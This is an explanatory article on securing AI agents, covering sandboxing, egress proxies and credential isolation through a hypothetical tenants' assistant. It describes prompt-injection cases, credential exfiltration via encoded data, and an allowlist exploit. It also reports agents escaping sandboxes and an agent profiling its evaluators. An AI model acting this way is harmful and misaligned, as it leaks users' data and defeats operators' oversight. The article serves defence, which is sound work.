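# Deploying AI agents safely in a research sandbox: isolation, prompt injection and output guardrails

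## What an agent does and what a public prototype exposes

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. A chatbot only answers, but an agent can also open a web page, run a program or send a message, then use the result to decide what to do next. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Companies sell agents that write software or order groceries. Research groups build smaller ones, sometimes for people unfamiliar with the term.

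An agent exposes its builders and users to risks that a chatbot mostly doesn't. Code that the model wrote runs on somebody's computer, so builders put it in a sandbox, an environment where software outside the model limits which files, processes and network connections the code can reach. Text that a stranger wrote can redirect the model, a weakness called prompt injection. People act on the model's output, so builders add output guardrails, which check what the model produces before a person sees it or a program uses it. How much these protections help depends on how the agent works.

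### The loop

A language model only produces text. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to *How tool use works*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which is a structured request that names the tool and gives its arguments. The surrounding software then carries out the request.

1. The software sends the model a prompt. It contains the standing instructions, a list of the available tools with the arguments each one takes, and the user's request.
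2. The model returns either a final answer in plain text or one or more tool calls.
3. If there are tool calls, the software runs them.
4. The software appends the calls and their results to the prompt and sends everything back to the model.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model returns text without a tool call, or until something else stops it, such as a length limit or a refusal.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Each new prompt repeats the previous one exactly and adds the latest results at the end. When the user sends another message, the prompt still includes the earlier conversation. The prompt and the model's output must together fit in the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle in one call. A single request can trigger hundreds of tool calls, so Codex replaces the history with a shorter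 version when the window starts to fill up.

An operator, the group that builds, runs and is responsible for an agent, has its main opportunity to intervene at step 3, where ordinary software can block the model's request before it takes effect. This applies only to tools that the operator's own software runs. Anthropic also offers tools, such as web search, that run on Anthropic's servers. There, one request from the operator may trigger several searches before any response comes back, so the operator can read the record afterwards but has no chance to intervene during the searches.

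The problem arises at step 4, because the context window puts the operator's instructions, the user's words and the text of some web page into one sequence. Bolin lists four roles (system, developer, user and assistant) that tell the model how much weight to give each item, but the model learns to respect that ranking in training, and no separate program enforces it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) found that tool results typically enter the context without any explicit mark of how far to trust them, and that most agents in effect treat the least trusted text they receive as if it had authority.

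### An assistant for a tenants' association

Suppose a university group builds an agent for a local tenants' association. Its four tools let it fetch pages on housing law, read documents that members upload, run Python for rent calculations, and post to the association's forum. A member uploads a letter from her landlord, who wants to raise her rent from €900 to €990. She asks the agent whether the increase is legal and whether it could post the answer in the forum's thread on rents. Say the law caps increases at 5% that year.

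| Model call | What the model produces | What the software does | What joins the context window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tool call: read the letter | Extracts the text of the file | The landlord's letter |
| 2 | Tool call: fetch the page on rent caps | Downloads the page | The text of the page |
| 3 | Tool call: run a calculation | Runs a few lines of Python | The highest lawful rent, €945 |
| 4 | Tool call: post to the forum | Publishes the post | A confirmation |
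| 5 | An answer in plain text | Shows it to the member and stops | The answer, kept for her next message |

Each row is one call to the model. GitHub describes the same kind of loop and notes that there are no hidden calls between steps, so a full log is possible. By the fourth call, when the assistant is about to publish something, its context window contains text written by the university group, the member, her landlord and whoever maintains the web page.

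The assistant also depends on secrets. The software uses a model API key to call the model, with calls billed to the university group, and a forum token to post under the assistant's name. The secrets also include members' records, such as names, addresses, leases and perhaps who is behind on the rent. The key and token can stay out of the model's context window, because the model receives only a description of each tool and the result, and the software can supply the credentials when it carries out a call. But a lease has to enter the context window if the question is about the lease. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, warns that agents attract attackers because they gather user data, an organisation's documents and API keys in one place.

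Four parties have a hand in what the assistant does:

- The operator is the university group. It writes the standing instructions and chooses the tools.
- The members use the assistant, and the records are about them.
- Outsiders write much of what it reads. They include the editors of legal websites, landlords, letting agents and, at one remove, the authors of the Python packages it runs.
- The model provider is the company that runs the model. It receives the entire context window with every call, and it may replace the model with a newer one.

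Chu describes the usual ranking of instructions as developer first, then operator, then user, with the surrounding environment last. The landlord's letter is hard to place in that ranking because a trusted member uploaded it in good faith, but the landlord she is in dispute with wrote all of it.

### Three sources of harm

In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser on the user's behalf. (In the sense of "operator" used above, the operator was OpenAI.) OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) sorted the dangers by whether the user, the model or the website might be at fault. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, a more recent account of the company's own agents, divides them in nearly the same way, but its outside attackers may also use conventional attacks on the software around the model.

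User misuse comes first in both. A member who has fallen out with her neighbour asks the assistant to summarise the neighbour's lease. The association's secretary would refuse, but if the assistant's software can read every record, the member may get information from records she couldn't open herself. Security engineers call this a confused deputy, a program that uses its wide permissions on behalf of someone with narrower ones. Anthropic's category of misuse includes carelessness as well as malice.

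Model error is harm that nobody intends. The assistant uses last year's rent cap and posts that an increase is unlawful when it isn't, so a few members withhold rent. OpenAI tested its browser agent, without safeguards, on 100 prompts resembling everyday tasks and counted 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight could be easily undone within minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. The test used an early 2025 model, and models have since become far more competent, but they can still cause unintended harm. Anthropic reports that more capable models make fewer plain mistakes but are better at finding routes to a goal that nobody thought to forbid, and that its own models have "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to finish a task.

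The third source is instructions planted in content. The landlord's letter might contain an instruction to AI systems, easy for a tenant to overlook, to publish the member's file on the forum. This is prompt injection, in which text makes a model follow instructions from someone without the authority to give them. It is called indirect when the text is in content that the agent reads, as it is here.

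Real incidents do not always fit these categories. In February 2026 an Anthropic researcher, in a controlled exercise, sent an employee what looked like a colleague's request to run a ready-made prompt. The prompt's routine steps included one that sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. In 25 runs, Claude completed the theft 24 times. The attacker wrote the instructions but a legitimate user entered them, so a safeguard that checks for departures from the user's wishes could not have detected the attack. A tenant could likewise enter a malicious "deposit checker" prompt from a Facebook group. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and outgoing traffic would have stopped the theft, because they apply regardless of who is to blame.

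The division between errors and attacks still affects what a test can show. Errors turn up in ordinary use, so a test on ordinary requests gives a fair idea of how many to expect. It is a poorer guide to attacks, because someone who wants to read her neighbour's lease will try different wordings and keep the one that works.

### Guarantees and measured rates

Claims about agent safeguards are either guarantees or measured rates, which are easy to confuse because both sound like assurances. A guarantee holds for every input as long as its stated assumptions hold. A measured rate is how often a safeguard worked in a test, and it may not hold for inputs unlike those tested.

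"The process cannot open this file" is a different kind of claim from "the model refused in 99% of tests". To make the first claim true, the operator stores the neighbour's lease where the assistant's Python process has no permission to read. Whenever the process tries to open the file, the kernel (the core of the operating system) checks the permission and returns an error, regardless of how the prompt is worded or how many times the process has tried.

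The second claim describes a sample of improper requests that somebody wrote, of which the model refused 99 in 100. If each further attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, a person who tried 100 times would have a 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic's own figures show that persistence also helps when each attempt is much less likely to succeed. On a public benchmark for prompt injection, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal in a given test) against Claude Opus 4.7 was roughly 0.1% for a single attempt and around 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts, which the attacker revises in response to the defence. Repetition alone could explain a rise of that order, since 100 independent tries at 0.1% would succeed at least once about 9.5% of the time.

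A perfect score isn't a guarantee either. Zero failures in 100 tests is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to about 3%, and even that assumes that real requests resemble the tested ones. OpenAI noted in 2025, about its own results, that 100% in an evaluation does not guarantee the same in deployment. A score also applies only to the model tested. When OpenAI moved its browser agent to a newer model a few months later, refusals of illicit activities on the same evaluation went from 97% to 100%. An operator whose provider changes the model has to measure again to find out whether the score rose or fell.

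Guarantees have their own weak point, which is the clause about assumptions. "The process cannot open this file" assumes at least the following:

- The kernel has no flaw that lets a process get round the check.
- The permissions are what the operator believes they are. Anthropic warns about symbolic links, small files that point to other files: one inside a permitted folder can lead outside it unless the software follows the link before it checks the location.
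- No other tool offers a way round. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only the tool that runs shell commands, and that tools from other suppliers have to enforce limits of their own. If the assistant's document reader runs outside the sandbox with access to every record, restricting Python achieves little.
- The contents are not already somewhere else. Once the lease is in the context window, nothing needs to open the file.

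Anthropic found that widely used isolation software held up across its products, while the parts it had written itself failed. A small group should probably expect the same of its own code. The property also covers only opening one file from one process. The claim that "the neighbour's lease stays private" is broader and needs further assumptions about the network and the forum.

Measured rates are still useful. File permissions can't prevent an agent from quoting a rent cap from the wrong year, and for that kind of harm a rate may be all the operator can get. Anthropic splits the risk of an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better training and filters mainly reduce the likelihood, and measured rates roughly track that progress. Restricting access caps the damage, even from failures that nobody tested for.

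### What makes the prototype community-facing

The assistant is a prototype that members of the community use, but few staff watch it and its builders are still learning how it behaves. Any one of these conditions would be manageable alone. A laboratory demo also behaves in unfamiliar ways, but it can mislead only the people who built it. A bank's chatbot has real customers, but presumably also a team that reads the alerts. The tenants' assistant might have one doctoral student who checks the logs on weekday mornings, so anything it posts on Friday night can stay up until Monday.

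Its users can't fill the gap. Anthropic argues that the strength of isolation should depend on how well the user can judge what the agent is about to do, and it gives office workers a stricter boundary than programmers, who can read a shell command before they approve it. Most tenants are like the office workers in this respect. Testing before release also has limits. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners point out that an agent may act differently on identical prompts and that current evaluations only partly capture real conditions. They advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

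By that standard the assistant is a doubtful case, because looking up a rent cap is low-risk enough but a folder of members' leases is sensitive. Answering the rent question above required only the letter the member had supplied, with no access to anyone else's records.

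## What a sandbox isolates: code, files and the operating system

The university group could write "never open another member's lease" into the assistant's standing instructions, and the model would probably comply nearly every time. A sandbox covers the remaining cases because software outside the model enforces its limits. A limit counts as part of the sandbox only if text the model reads, such as a landlord's letter, cannot lift it.

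The word "sandbox" is also used for three things that don't by themselves isolate the code an agent runs. One is a staging server, a copy of a live service where developers try out changes before release. It protects the live service from a bad update, but a script running there may be able to read every file on the machine, sometimes including copies of real data. Another is a simulated test environment, which replaces the outside world with a fake one containing, for example, invented tenants and a forum with no real readers. Mistakes there do little harm because the tenants aren't real, but the Python code still runs on a real computer. The third is a regulatory sandbox, a legal arrangement in which an authority lets an organisation try a new product under supervision, sometimes with certain rules relaxed. The EU's AI Act provides for regulatory sandboxes, but the group could join one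 and still give its assistant access to every lease.

### One forbidden read at four levels of isolation

Suppose the assistant writes a Python script to calculate a rent, and the script also tries to open the neighbour's lease, in another folder on the same computer. The model may have confused two file names, or the landlord's letter may have contained an instruction to open the lease. Python can't read the disk directly, so it makes a system call, here a request to the kernel to open the file at a given location. Each level of isolation handles that request differently.

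Under operating-system policy, the script runs on the ordinary system, and the kernel applies extra rules to it. On a Mac, this is done with Seatbelt. On Linux, the bubblewrap tool starts the script with its own view of the file system, from which the operator can leave out folders, and a kernel feature called seccomp blocks whole types of system call. Seccomp alone couldn't protect the lease, because its filter checks the type of call and can't read the file's name. Protecting the lease requires a Seatbelt rule or a bubblewrap view, and in either case the computer's own kernel returns the error.

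According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, the manual page for this feature in its programming agent Claude Code, commands can by default write only in the current project's folder but can read almost the entire computer. The script could therefore read the lease unless the operator added a rule denying access to its folder. The sandbox rules also apply to any program the script starts, but not to Claude Code's built-in tools for reading and editing files, which have separate permissions. If bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without a sandbox, unless the operator has changed the default setting.

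The script still shares a kernel with everything else on the host, the computer that runs the sandbox. If a permitted system call has a bug, the script may be able to exploit that bug to take over the host. The documentation for gVisor, an alternative approach, describes such a program as one system call away from compromising the host.

A container packs a program together with its own file tree, process list and network settings. The lease isn't in that tree, so the host's kernel finds nothing at that location and returns an error. All the containers on a machine still share the host's kernel, and *Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes a sandbox built on virtual machines, points out that a kernel bug in one container is therefore a bug in all of them. The software that starts containers can also fail. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026),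 a survey of 39 papers, describes a since-patched flaw in runc, a widely used program for starting containers. A leftover reference to a folder on the host let a specially made container reach the host's files. The survey also covers a benchmark whose makers planted known kinds of weakness in containers, such as misconfigurations and excessive privileges. Capable frontier models found and exploited these weaknesses, so an agent may itself find a flaw in its container.

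gVisor puts a second kernel in between. Its main component, the Sentry, is an ordinary program that reimplements Linux's system calls, and the script's request goes there instead of to the host's kernel. gVisor's *Security Model* explains what happens next. The Sentry normally can't open files on the host, so it passes the request to a companion process, the Gofer, which supplies only files that the operator has mapped into the container. The lease isn't one of them, and the Sentry returns an error. (One configuration, directfs, lets the Sentry open files directly.) An attacker who wants to get out has to exploit both the Sentry and the host's kernel, which have no code in common.

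A virtual machine goes further by running a complete guest operating system with its own kernel and disk. The guest kernel looks for the lease on the guest's disk, doesn't find it, and returns an error. The guest and host still share the hardware, the hypervisor (the software that divides the hardware between them) and any host folder that the operator mounts in the guest.

MicroVMs are virtual machines with most of the parts removed. AWS's Firecracker, for example, simulates only a network card, a disk and a keyboard whose only key resets the machine. Having fewer devices leaves less code for an attacker to probe and also saves memory. *Firecracker* (2020) reports an overhead of about 3 MB per microVM, compared with 131 MB for QEMU, a general-purpose alternative.

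The evidence for ranking the four levels from weak to strong is patchy. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, considers containers weaker than microVMs but leaves open how Seatbelt compares, since that depends on the attacker. gVisor's developers, who have an interest in their own product, call virtual machines the gold standard of isolation but warn that virtualisation hardware alone doesn't make a system safe, because the code that simulates devices has bugs. Rashidi found that researchers almost never test isolation designs and access-control schemes against one another on a shared benchmark, so the usual order rests mostly on arguments about design. All four levels also share the processor, and none alone stops attacks that infer secrets from its timing.

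### What each level costs

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) lists typical start-up times for the common tools and for its own tool, a form of operating-system policy that starts in about 6 milliseconds.

| Isolation | Kernel that answers the script | Start-up time | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system policy (bubblewrap) | The host's | About 30 ms | Rules that fit each program; recent Ubuntu versions need an extra security profile |
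| Container (Docker without administrator rights) | The host's | About 300 ms | An image to rebuild when packages change; patches for the container software and the host's kernel |
| User-space kernel (gVisor) | The Sentry | About 200 ms | The same as for a container, plus gVisor itself; some programs need Linux features it lacks |
| MicroVM (Firecracker) | The guest's | About 100 ms | A guest kernel and disk image to patch; a host that supports hardware virtualisation |

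These times are rough because Wang and Zheng describe tests only for Sandlock and for Docker with administrator rights, and other sources give somewhat different figures. AWS says Firecracker starts in under 125 ms on one type of server. gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents* claims that its containers start in milliseconds, while gVisor's *Performance Guide* attributes most of the measured delay to Docker, which usually starts them. A full desktop virtual machine typically takes longer than any of these.

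Wang and Zheng care about milliseconds because a programming agent may run dozens of commands a minute, and an extra 300 ms on each of thirty commands adds nine seconds. The tenants' assistant runs only one or two calculations per question and spends far more time waiting for the model. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes healthcare agents running under gVisor, reports 500 to 3,000 ms for a model's response and only 2 to 5 ms of extra delay for each new network connection. gVisor doesn't slow down pure arithmetic, but it does slow down work with many small file operations.

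Upkeep probably matters more to a small group, because people tend not to use a sandbox that is a nuisance. In an informal survey by Prasakis, fewer than 40% of the 68 programmers who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox, although they knew what one was. Prasakis recruited them mostly through a professional network and university forums, so the figure is weak evidence at best.

### Anthropic's three architectures

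Anthropic said in May 2026 that it uses a different level of isolation for each of its three main agent products. On claude.ai, its chat website, code runs in gVisor containers on Anthropic's servers, each with a file system that lasts for one session. The code can't reach the user's computer. This sandbox mainly protects Anthropic's systems from customers, and customers from one another.

Claude Code and Cowork both work with real files on the user's computer. Claude Code, which is for programmers, uses operating-system policy for sandboxing. Cowork, which is for general office work, runs code in a full virtual machine that contains only two folders from the host, one chosen by the user and one for settings. The chosen folder can be read-only, fully writable, or writable without deletion.

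The danger to the user's files is much the same in Claude Code and Cowork, but Cowork has the heavier boundary because its users are less able to judge commands. Some legitimate commands don't work inside Claude Code's sandbox. When one fails, the agent may ask to run it again outside, and by default the user decides. That makes sense only if she can read the command. Anthropic gives the example of `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`, which deletes every file ending in ".tmp" from a folder and all its subfolders. A programmer can see that, but an office worker would be guessing, so asking for her approval would give her little protection.

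Anthropic gave Cowork a boundary with no exceptions. In the first version, the whole agent loop ran inside a virtual machine, and no outside process could let a command out. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, the agent couldn't run either, so Cowork couldn't help the user find the fault.

Anthropic then moved the loop to the host and left only code execution inside the virtual machine. It also moved local tool servers, the programs that give an agent extra tools, because they were hard to audit inside the virtual machine and some needed databases on the host. Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal, since the virtual machine still limits the files and network that the agent's code can reach. This is right for the script that tries to read the neighbour's lease, because the read still fails. But the virtual machine now isolates only the code that the agent sends to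 it, rather than the whole agent, so a bug in the loop or the tool servers is outside the boundary.

Strong isolation also blocks legitimate monitoring. Companies' security teams complained that their monitoring software couldn't track activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. For now, Anthropic lets them collect event logs afterwards, which doesn't replace live monitoring. A university's IT department may well raise the same objection.

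### Before the sandbox starts and after it ends

A sandbox can work correctly and still fail to protect its owner if harmful code runs before the limits apply or somewhere they don't reach. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of flaws of this kind in Claude Code. A programmer would download a stranger's project to review it, and the project would contain a settings file that made Claude Code run a command automatically. Claude Code asks users whether they trust a new folder, but it read the settings at startup and ran the command before asking.

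Rashidi lists two flaws of this kind, both since patched. CVE-2025-59536, fixed in version 1.0.111, let a project's code run before the user had accepted the trust prompt, and CVE-2026-21852, fixed in version 2.0.65, could leak the user's API keys. The model played no part in the attack Anthropic describes. Instead, the software outside the model that was supposed to enforce the limits followed instructions in an untrusted file. Enforcing limits outside the model is therefore necessary but not sufficient, because the limits must also be in force before anything reads untrusted input. Anthropic fixed the problem by not reading a project's settings until the user has accepted the prompt. The tenants' assistant can avoid it by loading its settings only from a folder that members' uploads never enter.

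The opposite case is a file that the agent writes inside the sandbox and a person later runs outside it. Docker's *Isolation layers*, which documents a microVM product for programming agents, gives several examples. Software projects contain files that run automatically when, for example, a programmer saves a version of her work or opens the project in an editor. If the microVM shares the project folder with the host, the agent can change such a file, and the new commands will run on the host with the programmer's permissions. This can happen without any failure in the microVM's isolation, and some of these files don't appear in the usual list of changes.

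Docker recommends that users review the agent's files as they would a contribution from a stranger. It also offers a mode in which the agent edits a private copy, and no changes reach the original until the user fetches them. The agent can still read everything in the original, including any passwords. *Tracekit Box* works similarly, with a separate decision for each file that leaves the sandbox. Sandlock can hold back all of a program's file changes, then apply or discard them together.

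A tenant might download a spreadsheet of her rent history with a macro in it and open it at home. The safest rule is to let only plain text and numbers out of the sandbox. That rules out some conveniences, but the group doesn't need them for rent calculations.

Files left in a sandbox after one session can be exposed in the next. Docker's sandboxes keep their files until the user deletes the sandbox, which suits a programmer who returns to the same project the next day. But if the association's members took turns in one sandbox, a letter one member left there on Monday would still be there on Tuesday, and the sandbox would allow another member's script to read it. gVisor's documentation advises separate sandboxes for different customers, because an attacker who takes over a program inside a sandbox gets access to everything that sandbox is allowed to access.

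What an agent leaves behind can also stay active. *Caging the Agents* cites case studies in which agents started background processes that kept running. Anthropic worries about planted instructions that end up in an agent's saved notes or in a shared folder, because the agent then reads them again every time it starts. Clearing all this away can be fast, and Rashidi mentions a system that returns a sandbox to an earlier state in under ten milliseconds. But a reset can only undo what happened inside the sandbox. It can't undo the effect of a forum post that forty members have already read. Sandlock, for instance, can discard changes to files but not network requests.

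### A sandbox for the tenants' assistant

Of Anthropic's products, claude.ai is the closest match, because members use the assistant through a website, the code runs on the operator's server, and the people to protect are mainly the other members. The best fit seems to be a gVisor container for each session, running on a small virtual server separate from the one that holds the loop, the keys and the association's records. Since most members can't judge commands, the software should be unable to run them outside the sandbox, even with permission.

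The argument against gVisor is that Wang and Zheng recommend a microVM wherever several users share a machine and some may be hostile. That arguably describes a service that accepts letters from landlords in the middle of disputes. But university servers are often virtual machines already, so a microVM such as Firecracker would need nested virtualisation, which administrators may not allow and gVisor doesn't require. The separate server also makes up for some of the difference, because a script that escaped from gVisor would still be inside a virtual machine that doesn't hold the archive of leases. If somebody else already maintains a microVM service on campus, the group should use that. A commercial service would send members' documents to another company.

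An ordinary container would be only slightly simpler to set up than gVisor. Perot and Chen (2026), in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, install gVisor on a standard Ubuntu server as one extra package and then add one option to each Docker command. Agents have also become better at escaping sandboxes. Prasakis recalls the OpenAI agents that found and combined several vulnerabilities, left their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI was testing hacking skills at the time, and a model that calculates rents has no such task, but the group doesn't control what instructions a letter might contain.

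The file permissions follow from what a rent calculation needs:

| Location | Access for Python | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Input folder | Read only | Copies of the documents the member uploaded in this session |
| Scratch folder | Read and write, up to 50 MB | Temporary files, held in memory |
| System files | Read only | Python and a fixed list of packages |
| Everything else | Absent | Other members' records, keys, the assistant's settings, Docker's control socket |

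The input folder should hold copies of files, not links. Docker warns that if a file in a shared folder is a hard link, a second name for a file stored elsewhere, the agent can reach the original file and folder rules won't prevent this. Docker's control socket is in the last row because a program with access to it can control the host. The assistant's document reader should run in a container with the same limits, because it opens files that landlords wrote and never needs more than one member's documents at a time.

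gVisor doesn't stop a script from using up the machine's memory or processor time. It leaves that to control groups, the Linux kernel's way of capping what a set of processes may use. Reasonable starting values would be 512 MB of memory, one processor and 32 processes, with the scratch folder counting towards the memory. Each calculation gets ten seconds. Control groups don't enforce a deadline, so the software that started the container has to keep time. A rent calculation should finish in well under a second, and a script that reaches any of these limits is probably stuck or doing something else. When that happens, the software should delete the entire container, because stopping only the script could leave its background processes running.

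Each session gets a new container. The software deletes it when the member leaves or after 30 minutes without activity, and starts a new one from the same read-only image even if she returns five minutes later. The software must also delete the conversation, which is stored with the agent loop outside the container. Otherwise, an instruction planted in the landlord's letter would remain in the context window after every file had been deleted. For the same reason, the prototype shouldn't keep long-term notes about members.

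If gVisor fails to start, the assistant should say that it can't calculate at the moment. The group can automatically test whether a container is running under gVisor by checking its kernel log for the joke messages that gVisor prints, about treasure maps and fork bombs. If they're missing, the container isn't running under gVisor. The group can also place a dummy lease outside the permitted folders and have a script try to read it every time the server starts. If the script succeeds, something is wrong with the permissions.

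With these measures in place, the script can't open the neighbour's lease, but it still has to read the letter the member uploaded. File limits alone won't stop it from sending that letter to somebody. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that file and network limits are both needed, because an agent with open network access can send away any file it can read, and an agent with open file access can change the system until it gets network access.

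## Network access and credentials inside a sandbox

With the file permissions in place, a Python script in the tenants' assistant can read one member's documents and almost nothing else. But if its container has an ordinary internet connection, two or three lines of code could send those documents to any server in the world. A landlord's letter, for example, gives the tenant's name, address and rent, and may mention her arrears or her health. File permissions keep the script from leaking the whole archive, but they don't restrict where it can send the documents it can read.

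Network limits also fail without file limits, though less obviously. Suppose the script can contact only the association's forum but can read and write anywhere on the server. It could read the forum token and publish the neighbour's lease in a thread. It could edit the file that lists the permitted destinations. It could also copy the lease into the folder that holds the association's public web pages, where anyone who knew the file's name could download it without the script making a connection.

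Network traffic that leaves a sandbox is called egress. The usual way to limit it is an allowlist, which blocks traffic to any destination not on the list.

### One request through a proxy

Claude Code's sandbox enforces its allowlist with a proxy, a program that makes network connections on behalf of other programs. The proxy runs outside the sandbox, where the agent's code can't alter it. According to Anthropic, the sandbox can reach the internet only through a Unix domain socket (a channel between programs on the same computer) connected to the proxy.

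Suppose the tenants' assistant uses the same arrangement to fetch the housing ministry's page on rent caps:

1. The fetching program asks the proxy for an encrypted connection to the ministry's site, which it identifies by name.
2. The proxy looks for that name in the allowlist. If the name isn't there, the proxy refuses and records the attempt.
3. If the name is there, the proxy looks up the site's numerical address and opens a connection.
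4. The fetching program and the ministry's server agree on an encryption key. From then on the proxy passes data in both directions without being able to read it.
5. When the connection closes, the proxy records the time, the destination and the amount of data sent each way.

The proxy can control network access only if the sandbox has no other connection. Operators sometimes only set an environment variable that specifies the proxy, which a program can ignore. The proxy should also look up site addresses itself, because a lookup sends the site name outside the sandbox, and a made-up name can contain somebody's data. If an allowed page redirects to another site, the program has to make a new request, and the proxy checks the new name.

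Step 4 is the weak point because encryption hides which page the program requests and what it sends. The proxy can detect only that, say, 40 kilobytes went to the ministry. When a hosting company serves many sites from the same machines, the encrypted part of a request may even name a different site from the one the proxy approved.

A proxy that has to check more than the destination must decrypt the traffic. It presents itself as the ministry's site to the fetching program, which the operator has set up to accept this, reads the request, and opens a second encrypted connection to the real site. This is called a man-in-the-middle proxy, after the attack that works the same way. Operators can adapt Claude Code's proxy to apply their own rules to outgoing traffic. But each rule adds code that a small group has to get right, and Anthropic reports that the part that failed in its most consequential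 incident was a proxy it had built itself.

When a program in Claude Code's sandbox tries to connect to a destination that isn't on the allowlist, the proxy can prompt the user to approve it. The tenants' assistant should refuse the connection without prompting, because a member can't reliably tell whether an unfamiliar address belongs to a law library or to someone who registered it last week.

### Keeping credentials out of the sandbox

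A secret that never enters the sandbox can't leak from it. This is a guarantee in the sense used earlier, because code in the sandbox can send only what it can read or work out. If the secret is too long to guess and isn't in any file, setting, program memory or tool result in the sandbox, no code there can send it, whatever instructions the model has received. Anthropic makes the same point about credentials and adds that it holds whether the cause is a user, an attacker or a model that has found an inventive way to reach its goal.

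In Anthropic's phishing exercise, which lacked this separation, Claude Code sent out an employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. It could read the credentials because they were in a file in the employee's home folder. A filter that searched outgoing traffic for keys in their usual form might have missed the theft, because the prompt told Claude to encode the file's contents first.

The figure of 24 in 25 rules out a fluke, but it comes from a single prompt, so it isn't an estimate of how often such prompts succeed in general. According to Anthropic, a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same thing. The prompt remained a hazard after the exercise because the researchers shared it on the company's internal chat, which some of Anthropic's agents read. When somebody pointed this out, the researchers added a unique marker to the thread so they would notice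 if an agent picked it up.

Keeping secrets out of the sandbox is difficult in practice. Programs usually inherit settings from whatever started them, so a model API key meant for the agent loop can end up in a Python script's environment. Error messages sometimes include the failed request and its token. The tenants' group can check for these leaks by searching a newly started container, and the text that tools return, for the exact characters of each key.

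Operators may also overlook information that should be secret. Britain's AI Security Institute put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* reports that, despite some initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. In the tenants' assistant, a folder called "Petrova_eviction" would reveal a surname and an eviction to a script before it opened any files. Random folder names would easily prevent this.

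#### Using a token without holding it

Keeping a credential outside the sandbox protects the secret itself, but code in the sandbox may still be able to use it. Claude Code on the web, a version that runs on Anthropic's servers, is a useful example. Programmers keep a project and its history in a repository, often on GitHub, and upload changes with a program called git, which needs a token to do so. Anthropic keeps the real token in a proxy outside the sandbox and gives git a substitute credential with limited powers, which git uses to identify itself to the proxy. For each upload, the proxy checks the substitute credential, the repository and the branch (the line of versions the change would join). If these are correct, it attaches the real token and forwards the request to GitHub.

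Under this design, a deceived agent can't steal the token or use the proxy to upload to any branch except the permitted one. But it can still upload a harmful change or a private file to that branch, and if the repository is public, anyone can read the file. Many projects also run automatic tests after every upload, so the harmful change may run on another machine that holds its own credentials. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that the design keeps the user safe from further harm even if the code in the sandbox is compromised. The design does protect the token, but the claim is too optimistic about the repository.

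The forum token of the tenants' assistant needs the same treatment. A small posting service on the loop's server should hold the token, accept only the text of a reply from the model, and post it in the thread the member chose. The token should belong to an account that can add replies but can't delete posts, read private messages or change anyone's settings. A deceived agent could still post something false or private in the chosen thread.

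Short-lived credentials reduce the damage further. In Cowork, the user's credentials stay in the host's password store, and the virtual machine receives a token with reduced powers for that session only. Anthropic can revoke that token without affecting the user's login. The tenants' group could protect members' documents in the same way by issuing each session a token that opens only the files uploaded during that session. If the document reader then tried to open the neighbour's lease, the file store would block it, even if the request came from a program that the group trusts.

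None of this helps with the member's own letter, which the assistant has to read. Once the letter is in the sandbox, her privacy depends on where data can go.

### What an approved address allows

Cowork's allowlist included api.anthropic.com, the address through which programs use Anthropic's models, because Cowork can't work without it. An outside party reported a way to exploit this. A malicious file in the user's shared folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to Anthropic's file storage with that key. The proxy let the upload through because the destination was on the allowlist, so the files ended up in the attacker's account even though the sandbox, as Anthropic writes, "worked perfectly."

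Keeping the user's credentials on the host didn't stop the Cowork attack, because the attacker had supplied a key. The attack didn't need a suspicious destination either. When Anthropic introduced sandboxing for Claude Code, it said that a compromised agent couldn't "phone home to an attacker's server", but the Cowork attacker needed only an ordinary customer account at Anthropic.

Anthropic now suggests thinking of each allowlist entry as a grant of capabilities, since the sandbox can use every function at that address. It had previously thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. Cowork needed the entry for api.anthropic.com to call a model, but the entry also allowed file uploads to any Anthropic account.

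To repair the flaw, Anthropic put a man-in-the-middle proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine. The proxy passes a request to Anthropic's API only if it carries the session token issued to that virtual machine. It also blocks certain headers (labelled fields sent with a web request) that could make Anthropic's servers fetch material from somewhere else. A program could otherwise have used the approved address to reach unapproved ones.

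Anthropic couldn't make this check on its own servers, because requests from Cowork look the same there as requests from any other program, and the attacker's key was valid. Only the virtual machine had the information that the key was the wrong one for this user. But the proxy now runs in the same virtual machine as the code it restrains, so code that gained full control of the guest system could presumably tamper with it. The tenants' group can avoid this risk by running its check outside the sandbox, on a server that can already match each request to its session.

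Many ordinary services have the same problem. A code-hosting site lets anyone with an account create a project and upload files to it, and a translation service may fetch any page a user enters. Before allowing a destination, the group should ask whether a stranger with their own account could use it to store files, publish text or fetch other addresses. If so, the proxy needs to check which function and account each request uses, as well as its destination.

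### Routes the operator doesn't know about

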